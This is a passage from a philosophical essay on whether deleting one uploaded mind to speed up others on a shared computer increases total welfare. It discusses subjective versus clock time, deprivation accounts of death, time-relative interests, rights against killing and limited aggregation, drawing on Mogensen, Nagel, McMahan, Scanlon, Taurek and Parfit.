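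Whether anyone could tell the lives apart depends on which moments are compared. Matching moments by clock time makes the lives look very different, because half an hour into the simulations, one Simone may be middle-aged while another is a newborn. If moments are matched by subjective time, the lives are the same throughout, but this seems to assume that subjective time is the right measure. Mogensen therefore tries a neutral definition: two experiences are indistinguishable if their moments can be paired so that the subject could never tell apart the two moments in any pair.

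He then imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a steady pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In a second case, the same pain lasts two seconds. Each moment t in the shorter pain can be paired with the moment 2t in the longer one, and the paired moments feel exactly alike. The pains are therefore indistinguishable by the neutral definition, but the longer one is surely worse. So indistinguishable experiences need not be equally good or bad, and Simone's simulated lives need not be equally good either.

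Mogensen's example undermines one argument for subjective time without showing that clock time is the better measure. The mind runs at the same speed in both cases, so the two-second pain takes twice as much computation as the one-second pain. Bostrom would say it contains twice as much subjective time, and he could agree that it is worse. The two measures disagree when a one-second pain is rerun at half speed, so that the same steps take two seconds, and the example doesn't settle that case.

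A supporter of subjective time might say that the same computation must produce the same welfare, however long it takes. Mogensen replies that abstract models of computation leave out time. A Turing machine, the standard model, goes through a sequence of states with no specified duration. Conscious experience takes time, so he thinks such a model is incomplete. This is a fair objection to treating the model as proof, but it gives no reason to think that slower steps make a pain worse.

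Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, draws a more radical conclusion from pairing moments. Five minutes of steady pain can be paired, moment by moment, with fifteen minutes of it. Lee thinks that a long experience is a series of brief ones with no felt length of its own, and that clock time makes no difference to what an experience is like. If so, the two pains do not differ in themselves, though one may seem longer in retrospect.

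Lee admits that this conflicts with common sense. He thinks people choosing between two equally intense hours of pain would reasonably avoid the one in which their brain runs twice as fast. They also wouldn't be much comforted to hear that someone will later make the pain seem short. But he thinks such preferences may have no basis. If he is right, there may be no straightforward amount of pleasure to add up in either kind of time. The argument for deletion would then fail at premise 1, before reaching the question of whether faster computing produces more pleasure.

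### What happens between clock ticks

Mogensen summarised his paper in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. One commenter objected that changing a processor's clock speed hardly affects how fast signals travel through it. Slowing the clock mainly lengthens the wait before the next signals start. The commenter thought this wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, a slow upload is a fast one that keeps pausing, as Bostrom claimed.

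The objection assumes that experience stops during the wait. Mogensen's paper suggests that consciousness may instead work like a liquid crystal display, which holds each image until the next one replaces it. But if a stored state can sustain an experience until the next tick, presumably it could also do so in a suspended upload. An operator could then give a mind a thousand years of joy by halting it for that long at a happy moment.

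Whether the survivors gain anything in clock time could depend on what happens between computing steps. Suppose the shared machine runs its hundred minds one at a time, each at 100 times human speed. Each mind is then active for a hundredth of the time, or half a clock year out of 50. After one deletion, the others' turns come slightly more often, which gives each almost two more days of activity. If the minds experience nothing between turns, these gains add up to the half year that the deleted mind loses, so the total stays the same in clock time, as it does in subjective time.

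Now suppose that every mind has its own processors and runs all the time. Extra computing speeds up each mind's experience but doesn't give it any more clock time, so the survivors gain nothing if pleasure is measured by the clock. Someone who measures pleasure this way therefore has to know how the computer schedules its work before deciding whether the deletion reduces total pleasure, even though the minds themselves could not detect the difference in scheduling.

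Michael St. Jules raised a further problem in the comments. Experiences might be instantaneous, with gaps between them. A mind with twice as many would then seem to have twice as much pain, with no limit like the one Mogensen calculated. But the pain would last no time by the clock, however many experiences there were. Mogensen said he would have to think more about the objection. His first reaction was that it might be part of a wider puzzle about things that have zero size but still exist, like events that can happen although their probability is zero.

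Another commenter, Vasco, argued that time comes in smallest possible steps, each with its own state of mind. On his view, two runs with exactly the same states must last equally long, so strictly speaking, nobody can speed up an experience. Mogensen replied that a single frame of experience could last for many of these steps, and for more of them on a slower computer. Even in Vasco's toy example, slowing a mind down by repeating each state doubles its welfare from 2 to 4. Discrete time therefore supports subjective time only if each moment of experience counts once, however long it lasts.

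### A lifetime in a few minutes

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, another essay on the forum, defends subjective time with a game from the television series *Rick and Morty*. A player in an arcade puts on a headset, lives a whole simulated life and wakes up a few minutes later. Two other cases are playing an ordinary game for a few minutes, and playing for a few minutes but having false memories of a long life. If value is measured in clock time and the average happiness is the same, all three are worth the same. The essay rejects this as implausible because it makes decades of real experience count for so little.

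The author also argues that speeding up or slowing down every process in a brain must change the speed of its experience. Otherwise someone whose brain ran slowly might experience a conversation before it took place. This is a good reason to think that subjective time and clock time can differ. It doesn't yet explain why subjective time is the one that matters, and the author accepts that more argument is needed.

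The explanation offered depends on two ways of thinking about welfare. On the "container view", happiness is what matters and minds are simply where it occurs. On the "subject view", happiness matters because it is good for someone, so its amount depends on how much of that someone's mental life it fills. The essay writes the amount of welfare as

∫ E(t) dt on the container view, and ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt on the subject view,

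where E(t) is the level of welfare at clock time t and T′(t) is the speed of the subject's mental life. A survivor with a constant welfare level of 1 gets 50 units from the first formula and 50.505 from the second.

When the author put this idea to Mogensen, he replied that people might be their feelings rather than their thoughts. In that case, thinking faster would not mean that there is more of a subject to have the feelings. The author answers that it would be odd to measure other brain activities by the clock. A brain running at double speed processes a given amount of hormone in half the time, but nobody would say it has processed half as much. The comparison works if experience is something a brain processes, like the hormone. It works less well if pleasure is a state that lasts for some time, like the warmth of a room. The author lists unchanging mental states among the possible counterexamples.

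The subject view supports counting the survivors' extra experience in full, but it is uncomfortable for an operator who wants to delete a mind because it starts from the individuals who matter rather than from the happiness they contain. A utilitarian who adopts it can still add up gains and losses, but can't dismiss the deleted mind as a container whose happiness the operator has moved elsewhere.

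### How much confidence subjective time deserves

The same dispute affects how people compare the welfare of different animals. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see a light flickering at up to about 146 flashes per second. Humans see a steady light above about 60, and leatherback turtles above about 15. Some researchers take this as evidence that the bird has more experience in an hour than the turtle does.

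Jason Schukraft, whose research informed work on animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, reported in 2020 that he was 70% confident that species differ in their rate of experience in ways that matter morally. In the forum post, Mogensen says he finds 10 to 30% more plausible, though his view is not very stable. He is no more sceptical than Schukraft that rates of experience vary, but he is more sceptical that the variation matters morally. Both figures are personal judgements. A flicker test measures how rapid a change an animal can see, but it cannot establish whether an hour of the animal's life should count for more.

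Schukraft defends the importance of subjective time by comparing duration with intensity. Two people may feel different amounts of pain from the same electric shock, and the pain matters rather than the strength of the shock. He thinks that felt duration should likewise matter rather than clock time. Mogensen replies that the right parallel is between how long a hand touches a hot stove and how long the burn hurts. He says the duration of the pain matters more, but a clock can measure both.

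### The hundred minds by the clock

The deleted mind would have run at human speed, so its loss is 50 years by either measure. In subjective time, the survivors' gains cancel that loss. In clock time, if the survivors are conscious all the time, nothing cancels it, and the total falls from 5,000 years to 4,950. If the operator kept deleting minds until only one was left, the clock-time total would fall to 50 years.

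An operator who isn't sure which measure is right might weight each result by its probability. Let p be the probability that subjective time counts. Deleting one of a hundred equally happy minds then changes the expected total by 50p − 50, which is never positive. If the deleted mind enjoys life half as much as the others, the change is 50p − 25, so the operator expects to gain 10 units if p is 70% and lose 10 if p is 30%. This calculation borrows numbers that Schukraft and Mogensen gave for animals, and it assumes that moral uncertainty works like ordinary risk, which people dispute.

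Measuring by the clock also has a strange consequence. *The Value of Time* (2015), a blog post about theories of welfare, describes an "interesting and perhaps awkward result" that arises if people could speed up their lives, and slowing them down is just as awkward. If an operator halved the speed of all hundred minds, the machine would produce half as much experience, but by the clock nobody would lose anything. The operator could then use the spare computing to add another hundred minds, which would double the total clock time to 10,000 years.

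There would be good reason to keep slowing the mind down, perhaps to Hanson's ten-billionth of human speed, where memory becomes the main expense. At that speed, a mind would experience about a sixth of a second in 50 clock years. If its experience was pleasant throughout, it would have 50 years of pleasure as measured by the clock.

Someone who prefers clock time can avoid this by counting only the moments when a mind is conscious. If the slow mind is unconscious between its steps, it has hardly any pleasure. But then running it faster makes it conscious for more of each hour, and the same would be true of the survivors until they have no unconscious gaps left.

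## A mind is deleted painlessly and without warning: what it loses

So far we have counted the deleted mind's loss as 50 years only because it would have run for another 50 years. Suppose the mind is the pianist's upload. She is 30 subjective years old, is halfway through learning a sonata, and plans to play it for a friend next week. Between one note and the next, the operator stops her program and destroys every record of it, so she feels no pain and never finds out.

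According to premise 3 of the argument for deletion, the deleted mind loses only her future satisfaction. Some philosophers think this overstates her loss, because she won't be there to suffer it. Others think she loses something else as well.

### Whether she loses anything

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to the one who dies, because death has not come while we exist, and once it comes we no longer exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be the most influential argument against the claim that death can harm the person who dies. In *Death and the Value of Life*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the argument and distinguishes two assumptions in it: that a misfortune needs a victim who exists when it happens, and that the victim has to experience something.

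A total utilitarian doesn't have to settle whether deletion is bad for the one deleted. If the operator deletes the pianist, 50 years of playing and friendship never happen, and the sum is 50 units lower than if she had lived. Epicurus's argument matters more to someone with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists in any case. If deletion is never bad for the one deleted, someone with this view seems free to count the survivors' gains and ignore the loss.

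But the survivors' gain is also extra life, about six months each. If the pianist loses nothing by stopping 50 years early, a survivor would lose nothing by stopping six months early, and then the operator has no benefit to weigh against the pianist's deletion. An Epicurean could reply that the extra six months will be pleasant while they last, but the pianist's 50 years would have been pleasant too.

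### The life she would have had

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, gave the modern reply to Epicurus, which philosophers call the deprivation account. Being dead is not an unpleasant condition, and nobody thinks Shakespeare has had more of it to endure than Proust. Death is bad because of the good life it takes away. The size of the loss is

value of the life she would have had − value of the life she had.

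If each year of the pianist's life is worth one unit, she loses 80 − 30 = 50 units. Her first 30 years are in both totals and cancel out, so a happy past doesn't change how bad deletion is.

Nagel argues that a person can suffer a loss without feeling it. In his view, a man whose friends betray him has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. Nagel thinks people are upset to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, rather than the other way round. His other example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The patient is happy as long as he is fed and dry, but people pity him because they compare his condition with the life he could have been leading.

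It is harder to say when the pianist suffers her loss. Nagel answers that some misfortunes don't happen at a particular time, even though we can say when their victims lived. We can calculate the sum of good and bad moments without dating the loss, because deletion adds no bad moment and only removes good ones.

He also thinks that experience is worth having apart from what is pleasant or unpleasant in it, so a life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. This would make a less happy mind's years worth more than its pleasures suggest, but it does not change the result of deleting one on the shared computer. Deletion moves 50 years of experience from that mind to the others, along with whatever value those years have merely as experience. If the deleted mind enjoys life half as much as the rest, the operator still gains 25 units.

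Nagel had more trouble with a puzzle from the Roman poet Lucretius, who asked why people mind not existing after death when nobody minds not having existed before birth. Nagel answered that an earlier death takes years from someone, while an earlier birth would have produced a different person. Nozick suggested a case that worried Nagel, in which people grow from spores that existed for ages before hatching, and someone finds a way to hatch them thousands of years early. Hatching late would then also deprive a person of life, but few would dread it as they dread death. Nagel concluded that his account had missed something about the prospect of permanent nothingness.

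A stored program is very similar to one of these spores. Suppose the machine stops on a fixed date. If the operator kept the pianist's upload in storage for ten years before first running it, she loses ten years, just as she would if the operator deleted her ten years early. A total utilitarian gives both losses the same weight. Anyone who thinks the deletion is much worse needs a reason that doesn't depend on the number of years.

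### When the future belongs to someone rather different

If the loss in death is simply the good life it takes away, the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, finds this deeply implausible because it implies that death is a greater misfortune for a fetus than for a young adult. He keeps the idea of deprivation but measures it differently.

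McMahan starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that people have reason to care about their own futures because of relations that can be stronger or weaker. A woman remembers what she did last year, carries out plans she made then and has much the same character. She is less closely connected to the person she will be at 80. For McMahan, the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how large the good will be when it comes and how strongly these relations connect the person now with the person who will enjoy it. On this view, a fetus has a long future but almost no connection to it, so it has only a weak interest in living.

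Suppose the pianist's connection to her later self falls steadily from 1 today to 0.2 in fifty subjective years. The average is 0.6, so her 50 lost years count as 30. If the operator still counts the survivors' gain as 50, an even exchange becomes a net gain of 20 years. Whether that is legitimate depends on how the survivors' extra time should count.

| How the survivors' 50 extra years count | Survivors gain | Pianist loses | Net result |
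|---|---|---|---|
| In full, because they will want them when the time comes | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| At the average factor of 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| At 0.2, the factor for the end of a life | 10 | 30 | −20 |

The most natural way to apply the discount gives the last row. Minds presumably change because of what they experience, so a faster mind changes sooner, and each survivor's six months come at the end of its life, when it is least like its present self. The middle row would be right if minds changed with time, however much they experienced, because running faster would then add a little experience to every stage of that change.

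An argument from McMahan gives the first row some support. He argued that even if a fetus has only weak interests in its future, injuring it before birth matters because the injury also frustrates the strong interests of the person it becomes. Killing the fetus is different, because those later interests never arise. By the same reasoning, the survivors' extra six months count in full, because in fifty years the survivors will exist and badly want them, while the pianist will not exist to want anything.

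The deletion appears to produce a net gain because this calculation counts the pianist's interests by one rule and everyone else's by another. If the operator keeps her, she too will have strong interests in each new year and will get those years, but the calculation leaves these interests out because the deletion prevents them. Someone who counts interests at the time they are satisfied should count hers the same way, which brings her loss back to 50 and the net result back to zero. Someone who counts only present interests should do that for everyone and accept a result of −20.

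McMahan has since come to doubt that later interests can always explain why prenatal injury is wrong. A child born with spina bifida may grow up to have a career, a partner and children she would never otherwise have had, and it might not be rational for her to regret the injury that led to them. A one per cent change in speed is unlikely to give a survivor different loves and ambitions, but 99 deletions would almost certainly give the last survivor different ones.

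The discount also depends on what connects a mind to its future. Parfit thought it was enough for a later mind to resemble the earlier one in the right ways, whatever the cause. McMahan requires both to be states of the same working brain matter, and would say that someone replaced by a perfect replica had not survived. It isn't clear what McMahan's requirement implies for a program. If the processors are the equivalent of a brain, a mind that the operator was about to move to new chips loses almost no future when it is deleted.

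A worse difficulty is that an operator who wipes the pianist's memory every night weakens her connection to the next day, and so reduces what she loses if she is deleted. The first wipe would go against her interests, but after that, each new version of her has little at stake beyond the evening. A total utilitarian who counts pleasure when it occurs avoids this result, because tomorrow's music is as pleasant to a listener who has forgotten today as to anyone else.

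### What she wanted

If satisfaction means fulfilled desire, deletion also frustrates desires the pianist already has. She wanted to finish the sonata and play it for her friend, and now she will do neither. In *Preferences, Death, and Killing* (1992), McMahan considers whether frustrated desires could explain everything that is bad about death.

One objection is that people seldom think about staying alive. Bostrom imagines someone who enjoys all sorts of activities but has never wished for his life to continue. Killing him would still frustrate his desires, such as his desire to go on a skiing trip he is looking forward to. Deleting a mind can likewise frustrate its plans, even if it has no opinion about its own survival.

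A harder case is a mind that listens to one piece of music after another and never plans ahead. Deleting it frustrates no desire it has ever had. It would have formed new desires, such as wanting, halfway through a song, to hear the end, and a total utilitarian who counts fulfilled desires will include those in the loss. Someone who counts only desires formed before the deletion will find no loss, even though the mind would have enjoyed itself for another 50 years. This seems a good reason not to measure the loss by existing desires alone.

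A mind might also have wanted for thirty years to go on living, then stopped caring last week. Bostrom discusses a sailor who wanted a burial at sea all his life but asked in his final week to lie beside his wife. If only duration matters, the old wish counts for far more. Bostrom answers that the new wish may be better informed, or may show what the sailor had wanted all along. If neither is true, he accepts that someone whose only aim is to satisfy desires should follow the old wish. The operator would then have to count the mind's thirty years of wanting to live, and could not treat a week of indifference as permission to delete it.

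Designers could also build minds that want to die. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses Sun Probe, a conscious instrument that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined. Its makers made it want to plunge into the sun while sending back data, and it does so with joy. Bradley and Saad doubt that this wish settles whether its death is acceptable. They think a mind ought to have the chance to reflect on its values and change them, and that its death could become wrong if its values changed. An operator who deletes a mind without warning doesn't give it that chance.

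Bostrom also uses desires about one's own future to argue that extending a life is better than starting one. Suppose ten years of life could go to either an existing person or a new one, and would be equally good either way. Either person would satisfy the same desires during those years. But the extra time would also fulfill the existing person's long-held desire to do well later on, whereas a new person has no earlier desires to fulfill.

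This helps the pianist against a newcomer, but not against the other 99 minds, who also exist already. It may even favour them. Suppose all hundred minds are 30 years old. On average, the pianist would have wanted a good future for 55 years before each year she loses, while the survivors will have wanted one for 80 years before their extra months. If every past year of wanting counts equally, the survivors' months satisfy more desire than the same amount of her life would have. Bostrom notes that people care less about their distant futures. At a discount of three per cent a year, the gap nearly closes, because the 55 years count as about 26 and the 80 as about 30.

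Her desires are also more definite than the survivors'. She has a sonata to finish and a friend to see next week, while hardly any survivor has a plan that depends on six extra months fifty years from now. Bostrom finds it more plausible that only conscious desires count. If so, deleting her thwarts many of her wishes, while the extra time fulfils almost none of the survivors' current ones.

### A life with no natural end

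The machine in the central case stops after 50 years, which limits what any mind can lose. Without that limit, a mind that doesn't age might have had centuries ahead of it. Nagel's account sets no upper limit on the loss. Keats, who died at 25, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, but Nagel doubts that Tolstoy's death stops being a misfortune just because people rarely live longer. If the normal lifespan were a thousand years, he says, death at 80 would be a tragedy.

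Bradley and Saad apply this to digital people. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary mind that a company assembles from thousands of brain scans. If nobody otherwise mistreats her, and her medium gives her an indefinitely long life or access to greater goods, destroying her deprives her of much more than a typical human loses by dying. However, in the story Emma's mind ages even though her hardware doesn't, and she works far worse after about a hundred subjective years unless the company resets her. If each reset severs most of her ties to what came before, a thousand years of her existence may be more like a series of short lives than one long one.

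*Prudential Longtermism* is about how much of a person's interests could lie in the far future. In that chapter, Gustafsson and Kosonen work out how long someone would live without ageing. At the yearly risk of death that Americans face at about 30, which is 0.13%, life expectancy would be around 770 years. They then ask how much such a future is worth to the person now. Suppose each year contains well-being u, and a mind keeps a fraction w of its psychology from one year to the next. If connection is what matters, x more years are worth

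uw(1 − wˣ)/(1 − w),

which never exceeds uw/(1 − w), however long the life. A mind that keeps 99% of its psychology each year values the next 50 years at 39 good years and an endless future at only 99. For the years after the first century to matter ten thousand times as much as the century itself, the mind would have to keep 99.9999% a year. Gustafsson and Kosonen think it would have reason not to, because storing every old memory uses space it could spend on something more useful. If well-being kept improving, though, the gains could outrun the forgetting.

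The longer the minds on a shared machine can expect to live, the more the pianist loses by being deleted, but the survivors' gains grow in proportion, so the exchange gets no worse. Suppose the machine has a 0.13% chance of failing each year and nothing else ends a life. If the pianist is deleted, she loses 770 expected years and each of the 99 survivors gains nearly eight, so their total gain again equals her loss.

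The survivors' extra time no longer balances the pianist's loss if a mind's connection to its future weakens with time. If it weakens by one per cent with each subjective year, the pianist's future is worth about 88 years to her as she is now, and the survivors' extra time is worth about 10 to all of them together. Running faster adds years at the end of the survivors' lives, when little of their present selves is left, while deletion also takes the pianist's near future.

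Some philosophers doubt that so much life would be good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams disagreed with Nagel. He thought premature death was a misfortune but did not regret that people are mortal. Larry Temkin has complained that he has played his favourite rock records so often that they no longer give him much pleasure, and Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that he should try some new music. If boredom does set in, it reduces both the pianist's loss and the survivors' gains, but it reduces the survivors' gains more because their extra time comes last.

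Adding up the value of a mind's remaining years also means that losing a very long, dull future can be worse than losing a short, excellent one. If one mind has 50 excellent years left, each worth one unit, and another has 5,000 years, each worth a fiftieth of a unit, the first stands to lose 50 units and the second 100. An operator who had to delete one of them and wanted to minimize the loss would delete the happier mind. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this kind of conclusion within a single life and think it less strange than the parallel claim about huge populations.

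### Killing and failing to extend

Suppose the operator deletes the pianist one day before the machine stops for good. She loses a day, and each survivor gains about fourteen and a half minutes. Together the survivors gain as much time as she loses, as they did with 50 years, but here the amount is tiny. The deletion still seems seriously wrong to many people.

In McMahan's human version of this case, a man will die within a day and will spend it lying in bed. Killing him painlessly would hardly affect his interests, but McMahan thinks it would be wrong because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person with rights. Such a right, which the sum does not count, would belong to the pianist because of what she is and would be as strong on her last day as on her first.

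Bradley and Saad also appeal to the ordinary moral judgement that destroying a person is a serious wrong unless something like self-defence excuses it. Benefits to others don't undo that wrong, just as a thief doesn't repair a theft from you by giving a generous gift to a stranger. Each survivor's extra six months is like that gift, because it benefits someone other than the mind that was deleted. They add that people rightly set a very high bar for harming some to benefit others.

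The other 99 minds can complain that they lose life too. If the operator keeps the pianist, each of them stops six months sooner than it might have, which also adds up to 50 years. On the deprivation account, these losses are like hers. But the operator would be killing her by deleting her, and only failing to extend the others' lives by keeping her. Many people think there is a strong right not to be killed and a much weaker claim, if any, to more life when someone else would have to lose theirs.

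A second case isolates this distinction by keeping the size of the loss the same. The pianist's program develops a fault and will stop at noon. The operator can repair it, or can leave it alone and share the pianist's computing among the others. If the operator leaves it alone, the pianist loses 50 years and the others gain 50, as if the operator had deleted her. Someone who cares about the distinction may think the operator is allowed to let her stop but not to delete her, or at least that deleting her is worse.

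A utilitarian answers that in both cases she is gone because the operator wanted her share of the machine. People usually judge killers more harshly than those who let someone die, because killing tends to involve malice and to frighten others, and because a person who is left alone might still recover. None of these reasons applies when the fault is certain to stop her. So a utilitarian would treat the two operators alike, and someone who finds it monstrous to let her stop for a one per cent speed-up may agree.

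Utilitarians can also defend a rule against deletion by its results. An operator deciding case by case will sometimes misjudge which mind is less happy, and may be tempted to favour whoever pays for the machine. The surviving minds may also fear being deleted without warning. Deleting a mind that enjoys life half as much as the others gains 25 units, but the survivors' lives contain 5,000. If that fear made them half a per cent less happy, it would cancel the whole gain.

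The defence is weakest when the survivors never find out. If the operator is certain of the figures and can keep the deletion secret forever, a utilitarian has to say that it is right whenever it raises the total. They may add that no real operator could be that certain, so people's horror at the case is a poor guide to whether the deletion would be wrong. That is a fair point about operators, but the defence still makes the pianist's safety depend on the chance of a mistake and on how frightened the other 99 would be, whereas a right not to be killed was supposed to protect her for her own sake.

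## One injured technician against millions of viewers: may small gains be added up?

A right not to be killed would protect the pianist however much the survivors gained. Someone who doubts this right exists can still object to how the operator adds up the gains. The survivors gain 50 years only in total, since each of the 99 minds gains about six months.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example against adding up small gains this way in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is in the transmitter room of a television station when equipment falls on his arm. He can't free himself, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The staff could rescue him by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, but a World Cup match is on, with an hour left. They have to decide whether to help him now or wait until the match ends.

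If ten million people are watching, an interruption would make them miss a total of 2.5 million hours of football, or about 285 years. Someone who adds up pleasures and pains would have to conclude that, for a large enough audience, the interruption is worse than an hour of agony. Scanlon thinks the staff should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

His reason comes from contractualism, his theory that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In this theory, people can object to a principle only on behalf of individuals, one at a time. Jones can object to being left in agony for an hour, and a viewer can object to missing 15 minutes of a match. The viewer's objection is much weaker, and it doesn't get stronger when millions of others share it, because no single person would suffer their combined loss.

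If the operator compares the minds in this way, the pianist's 50 years easily outweigh any one survivor's six months. But they would also outweigh 40 years for each of the 99 survivors, and it is much harder to believe that the operator should save her in that case. Scanlon himself has become less sure of the theory, and writes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifying actions to others may have been a mistake. People can share his judgement about Jones without accepting the whole theory, but they still need some account of when numbers matter.

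### Whether numbers count at all

Comparing people one at a time gives no answer when their claims are equal. Suppose two racks of processors fail, one running a single mind and the other running two, and a technician has time to repair only one rack. Each mind would lose 50 years, so every comparison between two minds is a tie. Scanlon argues that the technician should still save the two. One mind on each side would produce a tie, so if adding a second mind to one side made no difference, that mind's claim would count for nothing.

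Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, denies even this. In his main example, one person needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. If he had no special connection to any of them, Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, since nobody stands to lose more than one life. Likewise, he says, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

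Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He agreed that nobody feels the combined pain, but denied that the amount of suffering is therefore the same however many people are in pain. A woman who has fifty headaches in a year suffers more than if she had one, even if she never has a migraine. Likewise, fifty people with one headache each can suffer more in total than one person with one headache.

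Taurek had also argued that the person who needs the whole supply may keep it for himself, so a stranger may give it to him. Parfit answered that people may give special weight to their own survival, but a stranger has no such reason to favour that person. Someone might be allowed to save her own arm rather than another person's life, but a rescuer would act wrongly if he saved one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Parfit held that giving each person equal weight means saving the larger group, since more people have more weight together.

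If Taurek is right, the argument for deletion fails at premise 4. But then the technician also has no reason to repair a rack running a thousand minds before a rack running one, and few people would accept that.

### Which small claims count

Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgements, that the staff should save Jones and that the technician should save the larger group. It allows small claims to be added together against a large claim only if each is big enough to be relevant to it. For example, saving many people from losing a limb may outweigh saving one person's life, but sparing any number of people a headache cannot.

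Voorhoeve (2014) defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* Tomlin (2017) sets out its steps before criticising it in *On Limited Aggregation*. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and two claims compete if nobody can satisfy both. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The rescuer drops the irrelevant claims, adds up the rest according to their strength, and satisfies the set of claims with the larger total.

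Scanlon suggested a similar rule in 1998. Tomlin notes that it fits awkwardly with Scanlon's own theory, because an objection that depends on how many people share it doesn't belong to any one of them.

The rule also needs a way to decide which claims are relevant. Voorhoeve bases this on what people may do for themselves. If someone may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life, then losing one's legs is relevant to dying. If she may not save her own finger rather than the stranger's life, then losing a finger is irrelevant, even if a million people would each lose one. Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that this test creates a spurious link between egoism and adding up harms. The more selfish someone thinks people are allowed to be, the more small harms she has to count against a stranger's life.

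### The shrinking share

Aggregate Relevant Claims is a rule about whom to help. Tomlin points out that someone could hold that preventing many headaches outweighs saving a life, yet still forbid killing anyone to prevent the headaches. The rule therefore applies most directly to an operator who can repair the pianist's faulty program. It also applies to deletion for anyone who sees no moral difference between deleting her and letting her stop.

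If the machine grows in proportion to the number of minds, the other minds still gain 50 years in total when the pianist stops, but each gains less.

| Minds on the machine | The pianist loses | Each other mind gains | The others gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| 10 | 50 years | 5.6 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 6 months | 50 years |
| 10,000 | 50 years | 1.8 days | 50 years |
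| 1,000,000 | 50 years | 26 minutes | 50 years |

A total utilitarian treats every row alike. Someone who accepts limited aggregation can treat them differently, because each survivor's gain is 1/(N − 1) of the pianist's loss, where N is the number of minds. If a gain must be at least 1/200 of the loss to be relevant, the survivors' gains count on a machine with up to 201 minds but not on a larger one.

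Voorhoeve's question about self-interest gives a plausible result at both ends of the table. Suppose a survivor owns a device that could give either her six more months or a stranger 50 more years. Many people would allow her to keep it, but hardly anyone would if it gave her only 26 more minutes. By this test, the operator could add up the gains of 99 survivors but not those of 999,999.

It is doubtful that six months is enough. Philosophers make up exchange rates for their examples, and these put the threshold for relevance in different places. In Tomlin's, about ten mild impairments equal one severe impairment, and ten severe impairments equal a death. A mild impairment is therefore roughly a hundredth as bad as death, and he supposes that it is irrelevant to death. Six months is about a hundredth of 50 years, so by that standard the survivors' gains would not count even with a hundred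 minds. In Wu's examples in *Aggregation and Reductio*, an arm is worth about a twentieth of a life and is relevant to it, while a finger is worth a four-hundredth and isn't. Six months falls between the two. Nobody offers these figures as measurements, but an operator using limited aggregation to justify deleting the pianist needs a fairly low threshold.

The operator also needs the survivors' relevant gains to outweigh the pianist's loss, but in the central case the two are equal. Voorhoeve's extra weight for the worse off would then favour the pianist, because she has had the shortest life. If she enjoyed each year half as much as the others, their gain would outweigh her loss unless the extra weight at least doubled her claim.

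The philosopher Alec Walen has suggested replacing the sharp line with a gradual discount, so that a claim loses weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens, until it counts for nothing. This removes the strange jump between 201 minds and 202. It also makes the first deletion harder to justify, because if six months counts for even slightly less than its full value, the survivors' gains no longer add up to 50 years.

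### Twenty-six minutes and fifty years

Perhaps 26 minutes doesn't count against 50 years because it is a different kind of good, not just a smaller amount of the same one. In 50 years the pianist could learn dozens of sonatas, form friendships and see them change, while in 26 minutes she could listen to one sonata. A million such periods contain a lot of listening, but nobody could learn an instrument in any one of them.

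In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) argues that adding up goods can go wrong even when they all belong to one person. He suggests that Rawls and Nozick may have led philosophers to look for the problem only in adding across different people. The pianist's case supports him. Suppose the operator could give her 50 more years as one continuous life or as a million sessions of 26 minutes, erasing her memory after each. The total time is the same, but she would have good reason to choose the continuous life, because she could never finish learning the sonata in the separate sessions.

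Unlike those sessions, each survivor's extra 26 minutes extend a life of 50 years, with its memories and projects intact. Most survivors would get little from the extra time, but a few might finish something important just before the machine stopped.

Suppose every mind works on one project after another, each taking a year, and the shutdown is equally likely to come at any point in a project. An extra 26 minutes gives a survivor about a one in 20,000 chance of finishing one more. Among a million minds, about 50 more projects get finished, which is as many as the pianist would have finished. In this example, small pieces of time produce as many large achievements as a whole life does, though the achievements belong to 50 different minds.

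This is a good answer to the complaint that 26 minutes can't contain anything worth having, but it doesn't remove every difference. The pianist's fifty projects could build on one another, so that only someone with her experience could do the fortieth, and she would be there to look back on them. The survivors' projects also belong to connected lives, but those lives are nearly as long and as connected without the extra minutes. Anyone who values a connected life for itself can say that the pianist loses something the survivors' gains don't replace.

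### Adding people to both sides

Tomlin once accepted limited aggregation but gave it up because of what happens when the people on one side have different needs. He supposes that a mild impairment is relevant to a severe impairment but not to death, and that ten severe impairments narrowly outweigh a death. A rescuer who can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment should therefore save the ten.

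Suppose one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the side of the ten. If each claim has to be relevant to the strongest claim against it, the one extra person counts, because the strongest claim against hers is severe impairment, but the billion don't, because the strongest claim against theirs is a death. The ten had only just outweighed the dying person, so the extra person's claim can tip the balance. The rescuer should then save the dying person instead of the ten, even though a billion people joined the side of the ten and only one joined the other.

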